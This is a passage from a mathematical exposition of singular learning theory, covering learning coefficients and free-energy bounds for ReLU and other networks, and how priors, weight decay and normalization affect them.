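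| Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, SiLU | Yes | With Gaussian inputs the L^s condition can fail |
| GELU | Yes | With Gaussian inputs the L^s condition still holds for one hidden layer |
| Softmax attention | Yes | The mask must not depend on the weights |
| ELU, softsign | No, the second derivative jumps | Harmless near weights where no unit receives exactly zero, if inputs are finite in number |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max-pooling | No, kinks | The input distribution decides whether K is analytic |
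| Top-k activations, hard mixture-of-experts routing | No, jumps | Whether the options that swap places agree at the tie; λ can exceed d/2 |
| Mixture of all experts with softmax weights | Yes | The experts must be analytic |
| Quantization of weights or activations | No, jumps | Whether it happens during training or only afterwards |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Yes, with a positive constant inside the root | Without the constant, only where the entries are not all equal (LayerNorm) or not all zero (RMSNorm) |
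| BatchNorm with batch statistics | Yes, but the likelihood does not split into one factor per example | Whether fixed batches can serve as the examples |
| BatchNorm with frozen statistics | Yes | The frozen values must not depend on the weights |

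## What can be proved for ReLU networks

ReLU networks have kinks, so they usually fall outside Watanabe's general proofs when their inputs vary continuously. Mathematicians have worked around this by bounding the free energy directly, by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear, and by using integration theorems that allow kinks. Each method recovers part of what Watanabe proved for analytic models.

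### An upper bound on the free energy needs no analyticity

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, start from an inequality that holds for smooth and kinked models alike. Apart from the term nLₙ(w₀), the free energy is −log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw. This expression is a concave function of Kₙ, so by Jensen's inequality its average over data sets is at most its value at the average of Kₙ, which is K:

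E[Fₙ] ≤ nL(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Nothing random remains on the right. Restricting the integral to a set U of weights makes it smaller, so the inequality still holds. If K ≤ c/n everywhere on U, then

E[Fₙ] ≤ nL(w₀) + c − log (prior volume of U).

An upper bound on the average free energy therefore requires only a large enough set of good weights. If the excess loss obeys the volume law, the set where K < 1/n gives

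E[Fₙ] ≤ nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + C.

This is the upper bound in Watanabe's formula, and it holds on average. The matching lower bound is harder to prove, because some weights may fit the noise in the data so well that Zₙ is much larger than an estimate based on K alone.

### The Nagayasu–Watanabe bound

The learner is a fully connected ReLU network with Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each output. The true function is a smaller ReLU network. Counting the input and output layers, the true network has T layers of widths t₁, …, t_T, and the learner has N ≥ T layers of widths H₁, …, H_N. The two networks have the same input and output widths. Each hidden layer of the learner is at least as wide as the corresponding true layer, and any additional hidden layer is at least as wide as the last true hidden layer. The examples are independent, the inputs have a finite mean square, and the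 prior density stays above some positive number on the set of weights that the proof uses.

Nagayasu and Watanabe build that set explicitly. Part of the learner copies the true weights and biases, each with an error of at most 1/√n. The spare units have negative weights and biases. Beyond the first hidden layer their inputs are non-negative, so they output exactly zero and their outgoing weights can have any value. In the additional layers, the working units have positive biases and a non-negative weight matrix close to the identity. Their inputs are never negative, so ReLU has no effect and these layers are linear. The output layer undoes the combined linear map, again up to errors of 1/√n.

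ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the errors cannot grow by more than a constant factor per layer. The learner's output differs from the true output by at most c(|x| + 1)/√n, which makes K at most a constant divided by n. The volume of the set shrinks by a factor 1/√n for every weight or bias that has to match a true one. All other weights range over intervals that don't depend on n. This gives

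E[Fₙ] ≤ nL(w₀) + λ_ReLU log n + C.

If the inputs are bounded or non-negative,

λ_ReLU = ½ Σ t_k (t_{k−1} + 1), summed over k = 2, …, T,

which is half the number of weights and biases in the true network. For other inputs, the bound has an extra term:

λ_ReLU = ½ [ t₃(H₂ − t₂) + Σ t_k (t_{k−1} + 1) ].

The extra term comes from spare units in the first hidden layer. A bounded input cannot activate a unit whose negative bias outweighs its incoming weights, but if inputs can be arbitrarily large in every direction, any nonzero incoming weights activate the unit for some of them. The proof then makes the weights leaving these units small instead. (The sentence after the theorem in the paper says that equation (39) equals half the number of parameters in the true network. Equation (39) is the version with the extra term; the sentence is true of equation (40).)

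Suppose the true network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. It has 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 parameters in the hidden layer and 1 × (3 + 1) = 4 in the output layer, so for bounded inputs λ_ReLU = ½(9 + 4) = 6.5. Making the learner wider or deeper does not change this value. By comparison, half the parameter count of a learner with two hidden layers of 100 units is about 5,250. For unbounded inputs and a learner with one hidden layer of 100 units, the general formula gives 6.5 + ½ × 97 = 55.

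Gaussian inputs are unbounded, but the bound does not need this extra term for them. A spare unit relu(u·x − c) with c > 0 is active only when u·x exceeds c. If |u| is below c/√(2 log n), the mean square of its output is below 1/n. With two inputs, the volume of the set of such u shrinks only like 1/log n, so each spare unit adds log log n to the bound instead of ½ log n.

λ_ReLU does not depend on the size of the learner, but the constant C does. In the learner with two hidden layers of 100 units, the second hidden layer has 97 spare units. To stay off, each needs negative weights from the three working units and a negative bias. If the weights and biases are independent and symmetric around zero under the prior, this has probability 1/16 per unit. The 97 units therefore add 97 log 16 ≈ 269 to C, while 6.5 log n is only about 90 at a million examples.

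### What the bound implies, and how tight it is

The expected generalization loss is the increase in E[Fₙ] when one sample is added, so the bound limits the total excess error over sample sizes 0 to n−1 to λ_ReLU log n + C. Nagayasu and Watanabe also bound the error at a single n by λ_ReLU/n, but for this they assume that the error has an expansion in 1/n. They don't prove that it does for ReLU networks, and their abstract leaves out this assumption when it states the conclusion about generalization.

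They also extend the bound to true functions that no ReLU network reproduces exactly, provided that some weights achieve K = o(1/n). For a fixed network, K does not depend on n, so this condition can hold as n grows only if K is zero. The extension therefore describes learners that grow with the data, in which case the approximating network and λ_ReLU grow too.

The bound is not tight. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The 2-3-1 network has three hidden units, so its function stays the same along three of its 13 parameter directions. If the three units switch on along different lines that all cross the input region, K grows quadratically in the remaining 10 directions, and the volume of {K < 1/n} shrinks like n^(−5). By the inequality above, the coefficient of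 log n is then at most 5 instead of 6.5. Spare units that are always off do not change this bound.

### Aoyagi's calculation by activation regions

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the exact value of λ, not just an upper bound, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU network is linear in x wherever the same units are on, so Aoyagi splits the input space into regions by which units are on and writes K as a sum of integrals over these regions.

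Within a region, the learner's error is a polynomial in x whose coefficients depend on the weights. Aoyagi proves that for a fixed region, the mean square of such a polynomial lies between two positive multiples of the sum of its squared coefficients. By the comparison rule, we can then replace K with this sum, which has no kinks. This reduces the problem to finding the learning coefficient of a linear network, which Aoyagi had already computed.

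The result applies when the source is realizable, the noise is Gaussian and the prior is positive at the optimum. Hidden units that switch on for the same inputs form a group, and each group contributes the learning coefficient of a linear network. If a group has as many units as the rank r of its weight product, its contribution is

½ r (outputs + inputs + 1 − r).

A unit can be left out if it outputs zero for all inputs at every parameter in a neighbourhood of the optimum. Aoyagi's example has two non-negative inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a unit that receives −x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is never positive.

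In the 2-3-1 network, each hidden unit forms its own group and contributes ½(1 + 2 + 1 − 1) = 1.5, so the total is 4.5. Aoyagi's model has no output bias, and adding one contributes another ½. This gives 5, which agrees with the count of parameter directions.

### Testing the step with moving boundaries

Aoyagi's comparison theorem applies to a fixed region, but the boundaries of the regions depend on the learner's weights. As the weights approach the optimum, a region may shrink to nothing, in which case the lower constant in the comparison goes to zero.

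For the single unit relu(x − b) with x uniform on [−1, 1], this is harmless because the interval between the learner's threshold and the true one contributes only |b|³/12 to K, which is about b²/4.

The step fails when two units of the learner share the work of one true unit. Let the learner be v₁ relu(x − b₁) + v₂ relu(x − b₂) and the true function relu(x), with the same inputs. Beyond all the thresholds, the learner's error is

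(v₁ + v₂ − 1)x − (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂).

Replacing K by the squares of these two coefficients gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But both coefficients are zero for v₁ = v₂ = ½, b₁ = b and b₂ = −b, while the learner still differs from relu(x) between −b and b. In that case

K = b³/24.

The two thresholds must therefore also lie close together. Near v₁ = v₂ = ½ and b₁ = b₂ = 0, K is comparable to

(v₁ + v₂ − 1)² + (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂)² + |b₁ − b₂|³,

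so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) and the local learning coefficient is 4/3. Letting the slopes inside the units vary, as Aoyagi's model does, changes neither the predicted 1 nor the actual 4/3.

The global coefficient can still agree with the formula, because if the prior allows thresholds above 1, the second unit can be off for every input, and near such weights λ is 1. But if the prior confines the thresholds to [−½, ½], the global coefficient is also 4/3. Kurumadani credits Aoyagi with obtaining the learning coefficient for ReLU, but the example shows that the formula needs a further assumption wherever several units share a boundary. This assumption matters most for local learning coefficients, which researchers estimate at a particular trained solution.

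Aoyagi derives the free energy formula from Watanabe's analytic factorization of the log-likelihood ratio, which is not available for ReLU networks with continuous inputs. The formula would therefore remain unproved for these networks even if the value of λ were correct.

### Volume laws from subanalytic geometry

The volume law holds for a class of functions much larger than the analytic ones. *On subanalytic geometry* (Valette, 2025) surveys this class. A set is semi-analytic if, near every point of the space, it can be described by finitely many analytic equations and inequalities. A globally subanalytic set is a projection of a semi-analytic set that also behaves well at infinity, and a function is globally subanalytic if its graph is such a set. Sums, products and compositions of globally subanalytic functions are also globally subanalytic. These functions may have kinks and even jumps,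 but sin x on the whole real line is not globally subanalytic, because it oscillates infinitely often.

The graph of ReLU consists of two half-lines, so every ReLU network is globally subanalytic in its inputs and weights together. Networks with max-pooling, top-k routing or rounding to a finite grid are also globally subanalytic. The same is true of networks with tanh, GELU or softmax attention if their weights and inputs are bounded.

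Comte, Lion and Rolin proved that the volume of each set in a globally subanalytic family, where finite, is a constructible function of the family's parameters (reported in Cluckers and Miller, 2009, *Stability Under Integration of Sums of Products of Real Globally Subanalytic Functions*). A constructible function is a finite sum of products of globally subanalytic functions and their logarithms. Cluckers and Miller show that integrating a constructible function over some of its variables gives another constructible function.

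For the volume law, the family consists of the sets {w in W : K(w) < ε}, and the only parameter is ε. Kaiser and Ruppert (2017), in *Asymptotics of parameterized exponential integrals given by Brownian motion on globally subanalytic sets*, note that near zero, a constructible function of one variable is a finite sum of convergent series in fractional powers, each multiplied by a whole-number power of the logarithm. Therefore, if K, W and the prior density are globally subanalytic,

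V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

with λ a rational number and m a positive integer. Unlike in the analytic case, λ can be 0, and it can exceed d/2.

### When K is subanalytic

If there are finitely many possible inputs, averaging over them keeps K globally subanalytic, because K is a finite sum of globally subanalytic functions, and the volume law holds. This covers a ReLU language model with a finite vocabulary and context length, if its weights lie in a bounded region of the required form and the prior is, for example, uniform.

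With continuous inputs, the theorem of Cluckers and Miller guarantees only that K is constructible. A direct argument proves more for a fully connected ReLU network with squared error and inputs uniform on a box, provided that the true function is also a ReLU network. For fixed weights, the input space splits into polytopes on which the error is linear in x. As long as the pattern of polytopes stays the same, their corners are ratios of polynomials in the weights. The integral of a polynomial over a polytope is a ratio of polynomials in its corners. K therefore consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials, and the volume law holds.

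Other input distributions can introduce logarithms. Suppose that x is the product of two independent numbers, each uniform on [0, 1], so that its density is log(1/x). Let the model be relu(b − x), with b uniform on [0, 1] and a true b of 0. Then

K(b) = b³ [ (1/6) log(1/b) + 11/36 ].

Solving K(b) = ε for small ε gives

V(ε) ≈ (18ε)^(1/3) (log 1/ε)^(−1/3).

The exponent of ε is 1/3, so λ is still defined. But the logarithm is raised to the power −1/3, and the volume law allows only non-negative integers there, so the multiplicity m is not defined. The integration theorems do not apply to V because K contains a logarithm and is not subanalytic.

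### Random fluctuations: finitely many inputs

Given the volume law, Jensen's inequality gives the upper bound on the average free energy. The theorems on subanalytic integration do not give the lower bound, because they apply to integrals that depend on a fixed number of parameters. The training loss depends on all n examples, so the number of parameters grows with n, and the theorems do not determine how the constants in the expansions change as it grows.

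If there are finitely many possible inputs, a short calculation closes this gap for realizable regression with Gaussian noise. Let g(x, w) be the network's error at input x, let n_x be the number of examples with that input, and define A(w) = ½ Σ n_x g(x, w)², summed over the possible inputs. Grouping the examples by input gives

nKₙ(w) = A(w) − Σ √n_x g(x, w) Z_x,

where the Z_x are independent standard normal variables, one for each input. Let Q be the sum of their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most √(2AQ) in size, which is at most A/2 + Q. Once every input has appeared with a frequency between half and twice its probability, A lies between nK/2 and 2nK. Hence

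nK/4 − Q ≤ nKₙ ≤ 3nK + Q for all w at once.

Multiplying n by a constant changes the integral of exp(−nK) only by a constant factor. The free energy therefore has Watanabe's λ log n and (m−1) log log n terms, with a remainder bounded in probability. The argument uses no property of the activation function beyond the volume law, so it also covers hard routing and rounding.

But the remainder depends on the number of possible inputs, because the average of Q equals this number. The result is useful for a toy problem with ten inputs. For language, the number of possible sequences is far larger than any training set, so the bound is too weak to be informative.

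### Random fluctuations: continuous inputs

With continuous inputs, the argument can break down even when K is a polynomial. Let the model be v·relu(x − b) with a true output of zero, x uniform on [0, 1], v in [−1, 1] and b in [0, 1]. The excess loss is

K(v, b) = v²(1 − b)³/6,

which is already a product of powers. The volume law holds with λ = 1/3 and m = 1.

Watanabe's proof divides the log-likelihood ratio by √K and requires the result to extend continuously to the best weights. For small v, this quotient is proportional to the noise times relu(x − b), rescaled to have a fixed variance. As b approaches 1, it depends only on the examples in an ever shorter interval next to x = 1. The quotients for two thresholds b and b′ become nearly uncorrelated when one interval is much shorter than the other, with a correlation of 0.15 when the lengths differ by a factor of 100.

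There are therefore infinitely many nearly independent fluctuations of the same size close to b = 1, and they have no continuous limit. Their largest value grows with n, but only about as fast as √(2 log log n), which is about 2.3 at a million examples.

The free energy formula still holds in this model. The weights that dominate Zₙ have 1 − b of order n^(−1/3). About n^(2/3) inputs lie above such thresholds, so the central limit theorem applies there. The extreme fluctuations at other thresholds contribute too little to change the order of Zₙ. In a larger network, a similar argument would have to account for many spare units at once. None of the three approaches provides such an argument for general ReLU networks with continuous inputs.

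### Does it matter that ReLU is a limit of analytic functions?

A common reply is that these difficulties do not matter in practice, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. Liam Carroll, a mathematician who has written an online introduction to singular learning theory, makes this argument with Swish, z/(1 + e^(−βz)). For large enough β, a computer cannot distinguish Swish from ReLU, and the loss surfaces and posteriors are then almost equal. Carroll adds that researchers have done little to work out how the posterior changes with β.

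We can test the argument on the network v·relu(wx), whose single unit can switch off completely. Let the true output be zero, x be uniform on [0, 1], the noise have variance 1 and the prior be uniform on [−1, 1]². If w is positive, K = v²w²/6. If w is negative or zero, the unit is off for every input and K = 0. The excess loss is therefore zero on half the square, so V(ε) tends to ½ as ε → 0, and λ = 0. An analytic model can have λ = 0 only if all weights give the same loss, because a nonconstant analytic function on the square is zero only on a set of area zero.

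Every weight w ≤ 0 reproduces the source exactly, so Zₙ is at least ½ exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) for every data set. This gives Fₙ ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + log 2, with no log n term. The excess generalization errors sum to at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 over all sample sizes.

Softplus with sharpness β, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, is analytic and differs from ReLU by at most (log 2)/β. If it replaces ReLU in this network, K is zero only when v = 0, because softplus is always positive. For any fixed β, K lies between two positive multiples of v² on the square. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every β, but the limiting ReLU network has λ = 0.

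The reason is that K becomes very small on half the square without reaching zero. At w = −1, for large β,

K ≈ (v²/2β³) ∫₀^∞ log²(1 + e^(−u)) du ≈ 0.15 v²/β³.

The data can detect this loss only when nK is about 1 or more, which requires n to be of order β³. For much smaller n, the softplus network's free energy stays close to that of the ReLU network. For much larger n, it grows as

½ log n − (3/2) log β + constant.

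The formula with λ = 1/2 is correct for each fixed β, but its remainder contains −(3/2) log β, which diverges as β grows. Letting β go to infinity first therefore gives 0, while letting n go to infinity first gives 1/2.

With β = 100, −log ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw is about 0.84 at a million examples and 3.7 at a billion, while the term ½ log n alone is 6.9 and 10.4. At a million examples, the ReLU network's coefficient, 0, describes this softplus network much better than the softplus network's own coefficient, ½.

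Carroll's argument is therefore right about the posterior at a fixed sample size, if β is large enough for that sample size. But it does not justify transferring λ from the analytic network to the ReLU network. The two excess losses differ by a small amount, but their ratio is infinite wherever the ReLU loss is exactly zero and the softplus loss is not, so the comparison rule does not apply.

The example also applies to networks with ordinary softplus units. Softplus with sharpness β, evaluated at z, equals ordinary softplus evaluated at βz and divided by β, so large incoming weights have the same effect as a sharp activation. The online essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes the more general objection that the coefficient from the infinite-data limit does not control generalization and free energy in the cases that matter. This objection holds for the softplus network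 while n is well below β³.

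## Checking the parameter space, the prior and the initialization

Watanabe's theorems assume that the weights range over a closed and bounded set W and that a fixed prior covers W. Most training code specifies neither. The weights can grow without limit, and the closest things to a prior are weight decay and the random initialization. This gap is harmless for some networks, but for others, including ordinary classifiers, it determines whether a learning coefficient exists and how much data is needed before the coefficient matters.

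### What compactness secures

If W is compact, some setting of the weights minimizes the loss L, because L is continuous and a continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. Troiani and Murfet obtain w₀ this way. If W is unbounded, the loss may approach its infimum only as the weights go to infinity. W₀ is then empty, and we can define K only as the excess loss over a value that no weights attain.

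Compactness also keeps the number of coordinate patches finite. With infinitely many patches, the numbers (h+1)/(2k) may have no minimum to serve as λ. For example, with a single weight w, K could be an analytic function with a zero of order 2j at every positive integer j. Near w = j, the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks like ε^(1/(2j)). If the prior is positive on the whole line, the total volume V(ε) shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no learning coefficient exists. If the weight is restricted to [0, 10.5], the smallest exponent is 1/20 and the volume law holds.

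The proof discards weights far from W₀, and compactness justifies that step. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* argues that a bounded W₀ is enough, since the contribution of distant weights then falls off exponentially. This argument also requires that K not approach zero at infinity.

A single SiLU unit with only a bias w breaks that condition. It outputs w/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If the true output is zero and the noise has variance 1, K is half the square of the output. The only best weight is w = 0, near which K ≈ w²/8, but K also tends to zero as w goes to −∞ and is already about 10⁻⁷ at w = −10. The near-optimal weights, those with K < ε, therefore include a distant piece that starts roughly at w = −½ log(1/ε). Under the prior density (r/2)e^(−r|w|), this piece has mass of about ε^(r/2), up to logarithms. If r is less than 1, it has more mass than the piece around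 zero when ε is small, and the exponent is r/2 instead of 1/2. A Gaussian prior gives the distant piece less mass than any power of ε, so the exponent stays at 1/2.

Maximum likelihood is also sensitive to unbounded weights. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* notes that without compactness, log-likelihood ratios in Gaussian mixtures grow like log log n instead of staying bounded.

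### Networks whose best weights lie at infinity

Some analytic networks have no best weights. Kranz and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks with common analytic activations, such as tanh and GELU, when the true function is a polynomial of degree at least 2. Such a network grows at most linearly along any ray of inputs, so it cannot equal the polynomial everywhere. Because it is analytic, it also cannot fit any sufficiently large data set exactly. Yet a network of fixed, moderate size can come arbitrarily close, so any choice of weights can be improved.

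For the function x², two softplus units are enough. Give them incoming weights u and −u, no biases, and the same outgoing weight v = 4/u². Softplus at z plus softplus at −z equals 2 log 2 + z²/4 − z⁴/96 + …, so after the output bias cancels the constant, the network computes

x² − u²x⁴/24 + …

For x uniform on [−1, 1] and noise of variance 1, K ≈ u⁴/10368, which is 1/(648v²). As u shrinks to zero, K goes to zero but v goes to infinity. On this path, getting K below one millionth requires an outgoing weight v of about 39.

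Kranz and colleagues then study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. They show that either the weights converge to a point where the gradient is zero, or they go to infinity while the loss approaches a limit. For polynomial targets and a large enough network and data set, whenever the loss falls below a certain positive threshold, the weights go to infinity and the loss tends to zero.

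They also trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials in one, two and four variables, using five activations and twenty random initializations. The norm of the weights grew as the loss fell, both in these networks and in GELU networks trained to solve two differential equations or classify handwritten digits. These runs are weaker evidence than the theorem, because we cannot tell from a finite run whether the weights are heading to infinity or to a distant minimum.

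The divergence theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent or ReLU. With ReLU, the polynomial problem has global minima. Adding a penalty on the squared weights also ensures that a global minimum exists for any activation.

For classifiers, L can have a minimum even when the training loss does not, and Watanabe's condition concerns L. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output weights always lowers the training loss, so that loss has no minimum. If a label is 1 with probability 0.99, L is minimized at log-odds of log 99 ≈ 4.6, but ten examples will all be 1 about 90% of the time, and the training loss then keeps falling as the log-odds grow. L lacks a minimum only if the labels are certain or if, as with the polynomial, the network can approach the true distribution but not equal it.

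### One model under three priors

The simplest classifier of this kind has one weight w and predicts the label 1 with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Suppose the label is always 1. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), or about e⁻ʷ for large w, and its infimum is zero. Every data set of size n is the same, so Kₙ = K and the free energy involves no randomness:

Fₙ = −log ∫ σ(w)ⁿ φ(w) dw.

With an exponential prior, a·e^(−aw) for w ≥ 0, the weights with K < ε are those above roughly log(1/ε). Their prior mass is about ε^a, so λ = a and m = 1, and the free energy is a·log n plus a constant. The learning coefficient λ therefore depends only on the prior's rate a and can be any positive number. With a = 3, λ is six times d/2, which is 1/2 here.

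The substitution t = e⁻ʷ explains this. It moves infinity to t = 0, where K = log(1 + t) is analytic, and turns the prior into a·t^(a−1). *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* mentions the general remedy, which is to add the points at infinity to W and check that the log-likelihood ratio extends analytically to them. In the new coordinate, the optimum is an ordinary point, but the prior is zero there if a > 1 and infinite if a < 1.

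Heavier tails behave similarly. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) studies a different parameter, the factor r that scales the likelihood, and finds non-regular asymptotics when the risk is minimized at r = ∞. If the excess risk falls like 1/r and the prior density like r^(−α−1), the prior mass where the risk is within ε of its infimum is of order ε^α, so the exponent is α.

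A Gaussian prior of width s centred at zero gives no exponent. The mass above log(1/ε) falls roughly like exp(−(log 1/ε)²/(2s²)), which is faster than any power of ε. The weights that dominate Zₙ balance the loss ne⁻ʷ against the prior cost w²/(2s²), and to leading order

Fₙ ~ (log n)²/(2s²).

The corrections are large. For s = 1 and a million examples, the leading term is 95, while the free energy is about 77. The slope of Fₙ against log n, which would converge to λ if the free energy formula held, is about 5 at a thousand examples and 11 at a million. It keeps growing like (log n)/s², although the model has only one weight. A reader who estimated λ at a single sample size would get a plausible number, even though the slope has no finite limit as n grows.

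A uniform prior on [0, B] makes W compact and restores the volume law, but the best weight is now w = B, on the boundary. The excess loss over that weight is about e⁻ʷ − e⁻ᴮ, and

V(ε) ≈ (1/B) log(1 + εeᴮ).

For ε far below e⁻ᴮ, V is εeᴮ/B, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Here λ exceeds d/2 = 1/2 because K decreases linearly towards the boundary instead of flattening out. Watanabe excludes this case by requiring a best weight vector in the interior. For ε far above e⁻ᴮ, V depends on ε only logarithmically, as if the exponent were zero.

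With B = 20, eᴮ is about 485 million. At a million examples, the free energy exceeds its minimum-loss term by 1.3, whereas log n is 13.8. The upper bound from the prior volume still applies at this sample size, although the λ law does not. The weights with K < 1/n have prior mass of about 0.31, so the excess is at most 1 − log 0.31 ≈ 2.2. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* develops a general framework for finite sample sizes.

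Computers store weights in a finite range, so W can be taken to be compact. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Setting B to this value satisfies the condition, but by the same calculation, the resulting λ would apply only to data sets of more than e^(10³⁸) examples.

### When the prior affects λ

These results seem to contradict a standard theorem, proved by Aoyagi, that the local learning coefficient and multiplicity at w₀ do not depend on the prior if the prior is positive at w₀. Near w₀, such a prior density lies between two positive constants, so replacing it with a constant changes the relevant integrals by at most a bounded factor.

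These results are consistent with the theorem, which needs a finite w₀. If we truncate the exponential and Gaussian priors at B, both are positive at the best weight, w = B, and give λ = 1, as the uniform prior does. The three free energies differ greatly while n is well below eᴮ and grow at the same rate only when n is well above it. Kurumadani assumes, as proofs usually do, that the prior has compact support and is positive at every weight vector that reproduces the source. A Gaussian prior must be truncated to meet this assumption.

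Even when the theorem applies, the prior affects the constant term. Under a Gaussian prior of width 1, a solution with squared norm 200 has a log density 50 lower than one with squared norm 100. This is larger than the effect of a difference of 1 in λ, which changes the free energy by 13.8 at a million examples.

A prior that vanishes at the optimum can change λ or m. When K = w^(2k) and the prior density is proportional to |w|^h near zero, with h above −1, λ = (h+1)/(2k). For K = w², a prior proportional to w² therefore raises λ from 1/2 to 3/2. For K = a²b², a prior proportional to |a| leaves λ at 1/2 but lowers m from 2 to 1, because only b still attains the minimum ratio (h+1)/(2k) = 1/2.

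Statisticians sometimes use such a prior on purpose. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it doesn't depend on how the model is parametrized. In singular models this determinant, and therefore the prior, is zero at the singular weights. For the network a·tanh(bx) with a true output of zero, weights in [0, 1]² and x uniform on [0, 1], a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Expanding tanh shows that Jeffreys' prior behaves like ab³ near the origin, so the candidates for λ are (1+1)/2 = 1 and (3+1)/2 = 2. The smaller one is λ, so λ = 1 and m = 1, the same as for a regular model with two weights.

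A prior that becomes infinite at the optimum lowers λ, and a change of parametrization can produce such a prior. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model interpolates between two functions as w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w in [0, 1]. If the truth is f₁, λ = 1/2. If the truth is f₂, K is proportional to w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. In terms of u = w⁸, K is then proportional to u², but a uniform prior on w becomes a prior on u with density u^(−7/8)/8. The formula with h = −7/8 and k = 1 again gives λ = 1/16. The small λ can therefore be attributed to either the architecture or the prior, depending on which parameter is used to describe the model.

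### Weight decay

Weight decay usually adds a penalty μ|w|²/2 to the average training loss. The posterior's exponent contains n times that loss, so the penalty acts like a Gaussian prior of variance 1/(nμ), which narrows as n grows. Watanabe's prior is the same for every n, so the theorem covers weight decay only if μ shrinks like 1/n. For a fixed μ, one can treat the penalty as part of the loss and study the learning coefficient of the sum.

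For the network abx with a true output of zero, the sum of the loss and the penalty is a²b² + μ(a² + b²)/2. Its only minimum is at the origin, where it is quadratic, so λ = 1 and m = 1 for every positive μ, compared with 1/2 and 2 without the penalty. The penalty confines a and b to a range of about 1/√(nμ), which is narrower than the square [−1, 1]² once n passes 1/μ. Inside that range, na²b² can still be as large as 1/(nμ²), so the original loss becomes negligible, and the new λ and m become accurate, only when n exceeds about 1/μ².

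For n well above 1/μ, the integral is

∫ exp(−n[a²b² + μ(a² + b²)/2]) φ dw ≈ ¼ √(π/n) g(nμ²/8),

where g(z) is eᶻ times the modified Bessel function K₀(z). It behaves like log(1/z) for small z and like √(π/(2z)) for large z. With μ = 10⁻⁴, the slope of the free energy against log n is 0.65 at a million examples, 0.82 at 10⁸ and 0.99 at 10¹⁰.

If the true output is cx with c between 0 and 1, the change comes at a smaller n. The best weights without a penalty form the curve ab = c, along which the penalty varies by an amount of order μ. Once n passes about 1/(μc), the penalty therefore selects the points a = b = ±√c (up to a small shift), and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. So at a million examples and μ = 10⁻⁴, weight decay has fixed the balance between the two layers if c = ½, but has only begun to change the exponent if c = 0.

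The λ of the penalized loss does not predict the network's error on new data. For c > 0, the penalty keeps ab at c − μ/2, which leaves an excess loss of μ²/4 however large n becomes. In the one-weight classifier, weight decay with μ = 10⁻⁴ puts the minimum at a finite weight, w ≈ 7.2, where a loss of about 7 × 10⁻⁴ also remains as n grows.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of this penalty and found that stronger regularization gave lower estimated local learning coefficients. This is compatible with the higher λ in the examples above because their estimator uses the loss without the penalty. Weight decay may move training towards more degenerate solutions of the original loss even though the penalized loss is less degenerate.

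### Scale-invariant weights

Normalization can make an unbounded set of weights harmless. If a layer divides its output by its size, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number changes nothing, so the loss depends only on their direction u = w/|w|. The directions form a sphere, which is compact. Writing w = ru, the prior enters only through

ρ(u) = ∫₀^∞ φ(ru) r^(d−1) dr,

which is a density on the sphere. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero with equal variances, ρ is constant. The theory then applies on the sphere, using finitely many coordinate patches, and λ is at most (d−1)/2 for a realizable analytic model.

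For example, suppose the output is (w·x)/|w|, with two weights and two independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and the true output is x₁. Then K = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the first axis. With a Gaussian prior of any width, θ is uniform, so V(ε) ≈ √(2ε)/π and λ = 1/2.

A growing weight norm in a normalized network is not evidence of a minimum at infinity. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is perpendicular to w, so every gradient descent step without weight decay increases |w|, whether or not any direction minimizes the loss.

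The constant δ that makes normalization analytic also removes its exact invariance to the scale of the weights. If the output is (w·x)/√(|w|² + δ), it never equals x₁ at finite w. Even when w points in the right direction, K ≈ δ²/(8|w|⁴), which goes to zero only as |w| goes to infinity. With a Gaussian prior of width 1, this adds about ¾(nδ²/2)^(1/3) to the free energy, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. For δ = 10⁻⁵ the added term reaches 1 only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ examples, so treating the normalization as exactly invariant is accurate for smaller data sets. A learned gain after the normalization, which many LayerNorm layers include, lets the network output exactly x₁ with finite weights.

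Residual connections weaken invariance more seriously. A transformer block adds its output to a running vector, so scaling up one block's output weights makes that block count for more relative to the others. The function stays the same only if everything added to the running vector, including the embeddings, is rescaled by the same factor and every later layer normalizes the vector with δ = 0 before using it. This leaves one scale direction instead of many separate ones. The input weights of a GELU layer are not scale-invariant, and neither is the final layer that produces the log-odds. The one-weight classifier shows what can happen in that final layer.

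### Why an initialization distribution is not a prior

The distribution from which practitioners draw initial weights, often a Gaussian, plays a different role from the prior φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a prior as a density that encodes which parameters are plausible before any data is seen. In Bayesian learning, this density multiplies the likelihood of every weight vector, however much data there is. The initialization distribution only determines the starting weights, which the optimizer then changes to produce the final ones.

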